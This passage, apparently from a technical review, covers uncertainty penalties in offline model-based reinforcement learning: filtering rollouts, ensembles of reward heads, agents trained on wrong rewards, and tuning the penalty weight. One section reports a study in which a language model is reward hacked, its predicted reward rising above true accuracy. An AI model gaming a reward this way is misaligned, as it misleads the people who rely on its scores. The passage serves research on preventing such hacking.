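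*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) also tested predictors on frozen image features. It reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error near the behaviour of a task policy, but no clear relation under random actions, where the correlation was 0.027.

A latent model's rollout can also drift back to familiar regions when the real environment would not. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes this drift in recurrent models like those in the earlier Dreamer agents. Disagreement is low in familiar regions, so a penalty based on it stays small even though the whole rollout has gone wrong. If those regions are also rewarding, the model overestimates the return. Khan and Šiljak did not find this drift in DINO-WM, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, so the drift may depend on the architecture.

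### Discarding unreliable rollouts

An agent can discard suspect rollouts instead of lowering their rewards. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added such a filter to Dreamer 3 in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. Five small networks predict the encoder's output for the next image, and their disagreement is the uncertainty u.

1. For each imagined step t, the program keeps a running mean mₜ and standard deviation sₜ of u.
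2. It flags a state if u > mₜ + 2sₜ.
3. It discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

Disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so a single threshold for all steps would mostly flag late steps. Separate statistics for each step worked better. A brief rise in uncertainty is not enough to remove a rollout, much as MOPO's soft penalty lets a policy pass briefly through risky states.

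In a driving simulator, the average distance travelled rose from 391 metres with Dreamer 3 to 502 metres. Crash intensity also rose, roughly in proportion to the distance. The full method also rewards the agent for exploring uncertain states in the real environment, but filtering alone still beat Dreamer 3.

This agent keeps collecting data and updating its model, so the results don't establish that the filter would protect a policy trained in a frozen model. The filter's thresholds also follow averages over roughly the last 200 batches. Unlike MOReL's fixed threshold, which is based on the recorded data, they would rise if the policy gradually moved into a region where the model is poor.

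### Do penalties cover the reward head?

Most of these estimates concern the next state, but the reward head can also misjudge the state it receives. If z is the true next state, ẑ the predicted one, r the true reward and r̂ the head's output, then

r̂(ẑ) − r(z) = [r̂(ẑ) − r(ẑ)] + [r(ẑ) − r(z)].

The first bracket is the reward head's own error, and the second is the error from the dynamics. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the error the same way. Its bound, like the simulation lemma's, grows faster with the horizon for dynamics errors than for reward errors.

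Disagreement about the next state relates only to the second bracket. Suppose five dynamics networks correctly predict where action B leads, but the frozen reward head assigns that state a reward of 3 instead of 0. Because the networks agree, the penalty is zero, and changing λ can't correct the error. RWM-O's penalty and Liu and colleagues' filter both omit reward uncertainty.

MOPO's networks predict reward along with the next state, so its penalty includes the reward, but only as one number among many. If a network predicts ten state variables with a spread of 1 each, raising the spread of the reward from 0 to 2 increases the overall spread by only 18%, from 3.16 to 3.74. A separate penalty for the reward would avoid this dilution. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its penalty on differences between reward predictions.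 It assumes that models tend to predict different rewards where they lack information and similar rewards where they have enough.

### What an ensemble of reward models can catch

Using several reward heads in an agent like Dreamer 4 would take little extra compute, because each head is small compared with the world model. The policy could then maximise the average of their predictions minus the standard deviation, or the lowest prediction. Suppose three heads score actions A and B. All three correctly give A a reward of 1, and B is worthless.

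| Predictions for B | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the first row, either cautious rule leads the agent to choose A. The heads extrapolated differently because the labels did not determine B's reward. In the second row, the heads share the error, so every rule leads the agent to choose B.

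Reward heads share many errors. If a labeller wrongly marks an outcome as good, all the heads learn the mistake. If they all receive the same frozen latent state, none can recover details the encoder dropped, such as the road tiles missing from the 2018 car-racing model. A reward given slightly too early, like the point for approaching a jewel, can also fit the labels so well that every head learns it.

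Disagreement between reward heads can also be false. Comparisons between clips don't determine the reward's zero point, so two heads trained on them could rank every clip identically and still differ by 5 at every step. An engineer has to put the heads on a common scale before treating their differences as uncertainty.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A penalty also gives the agent an incentive to stay where the estimated uncertainty is low. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed how strong this incentive can be by training agents on hopper data with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The agents often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer. Similar results appeared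 with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

MOReL's rule shows how this can happen. If every recorded reward is zero, a policy that first reaches unknown territory after H steps earns

−κ · γᴴ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is −36.6 if the policy leaves the known states after 100 steps and −0.66 if it leaves after 500. The policy therefore learns to stay in known states as long as possible, which for a hopping robot can mean not falling over.

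The data also have to favour good behaviour. In one example from Li, Misra and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid with a key and some lava. Recordings stop as soon as the agent touches lava but continue after it reaches the key, so the longest ones end at the key. A pessimistic learner that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible goes to the key under all three wrong rewards, while a policy that copies the recordings fails.

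Li, Misra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently pessimistic algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL, can perform well even when trained with wrong rewards. Their experiments used algorithms without world models, so the size of the effect in a frozen model is less certain. Even so, a pessimistic agent's good benchmark score does not establish that its reward head was right. Li and colleagues recommend retraining the agent with wrong rewards to see how much of the score depends on the reward.

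MOPO's results on the jumping and angled-running tasks are better evidence that the reward mattered, because an agent that only stayed close to the data would have had no reason to pursue the new rewards.

Broad data weaken the survival effect because they give the agent more ways to stay within situations the data cover, and the reward then determines which of these it learns. So broader data make the world model more accurate but can also make the agent more sensitive to errors in the reward head. If the data are biased towards behaviour that people do not want, even a correct reward may not produce the right policy.

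### Does early caution make later hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) report that caution in one stage of training can worsen reward hacking in the next. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter language model on human preferences at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping the model closer to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further to maximise the average score from three smaller reward models, and tracked each version's accuracy on school mathematics problems.

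They divided the predicted reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then measured the damage by how far, and for how long, the predicted reward rose above the true accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Their explanation is that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, and that the reward models disagree more about such answers.

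The evidence is weak. With three versions, the totals would come out in this order by chance one time in six. The entropy of the answers, which measures their variety, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of conservatism. The paper's own derivation implies that entropy should rise with conservatism, but the explanation requires it to fall. The second-stage penalty for moving away from the starting point also grew with conservatism, so the versions differed in both stages. In the least conservative run, the gap between the two scaled rewards reached about −3 million. A starting value near zero would produce numbers like that and make the measure unreliable.

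The experiment also did not penalise disagreement, so it did not test whether an ensemble penalty prevents hacking. It does raise the possibility that a policy trained cautiously in a frozen model may not stay protected if an engineer later fine-tunes it on the same reward head without a penalty.

### Choosing the penalty weight offline

The best penalty weight, λ, varies between tasks. When Lu, Ball and colleagues tuned their agents separately for each of the 12 D4RL datasets, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, partly because the type of penalty varied too. The average score rose from 34.2 for their rerun of MOPO to 65.2 for the tuned agents. But this search tested policies in the real environment, which an offline engineer cannot do. Imagined reward is no substitute for those tests, as the results for the Doom agent and MOReL show.

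As an alternative, Lu, Ball and colleagues adjusted λ automatically during training so that the penalty met a fixed target, which was the same for every dataset. This scored 49.0, well above MOPO but 16 points below the fully tuned agents. The tuned agents also had individually chosen rollout lengths, penalty types and numbers of networks, so the difference is not due to λ alone.

Another option is to correct the scale of the uncertainty first. *UNIQ* (2026), a method without a world model, does this with conformal calibration, because the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task. In the simplest form of conformal calibration, an engineer divides each error on held-out recordings by the disagreement at the same point and takes, say, the 90th percentile of these ratios. If that is 6, multiplying the disagreement by 6 covers 90% of the held-out errors. The same λ then has a more similar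 meaning across tasks.

This guarantee holds only for data like the held-out recordings, and policy training moves away from such data. The largest errors are also the hardest to cover. When Singh rescaled RWM-U's disagreement separately for each prediction length, the share of errors within one standard deviation was about right. But over 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. On episodes that the models had not trained on, only 72 of 180 checks were calibrated.

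An engineer can still look for rough limits on λ. To find a lower limit when the recordings come from several policies, the engineer could train the model without one policy's data, then replay that policy's actions in the model. If the penalised return is higher than the policy's recorded return, λ is too small even for known behaviour. To find an upper limit, the engineer could train a second policy with all predicted rewards set to zero. If it behaves much like the policy trained with those rewards, the penalty or the narrow data is determining the behaviour, and the reward head has little influence.

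These checks can leave a wide range of possible weights, and neither covers the new states that a policy may find. If a few real trials are possible, it is safer to start with a high weight and lower it gradually, because a robot trained with too high a weight mostly stands still.
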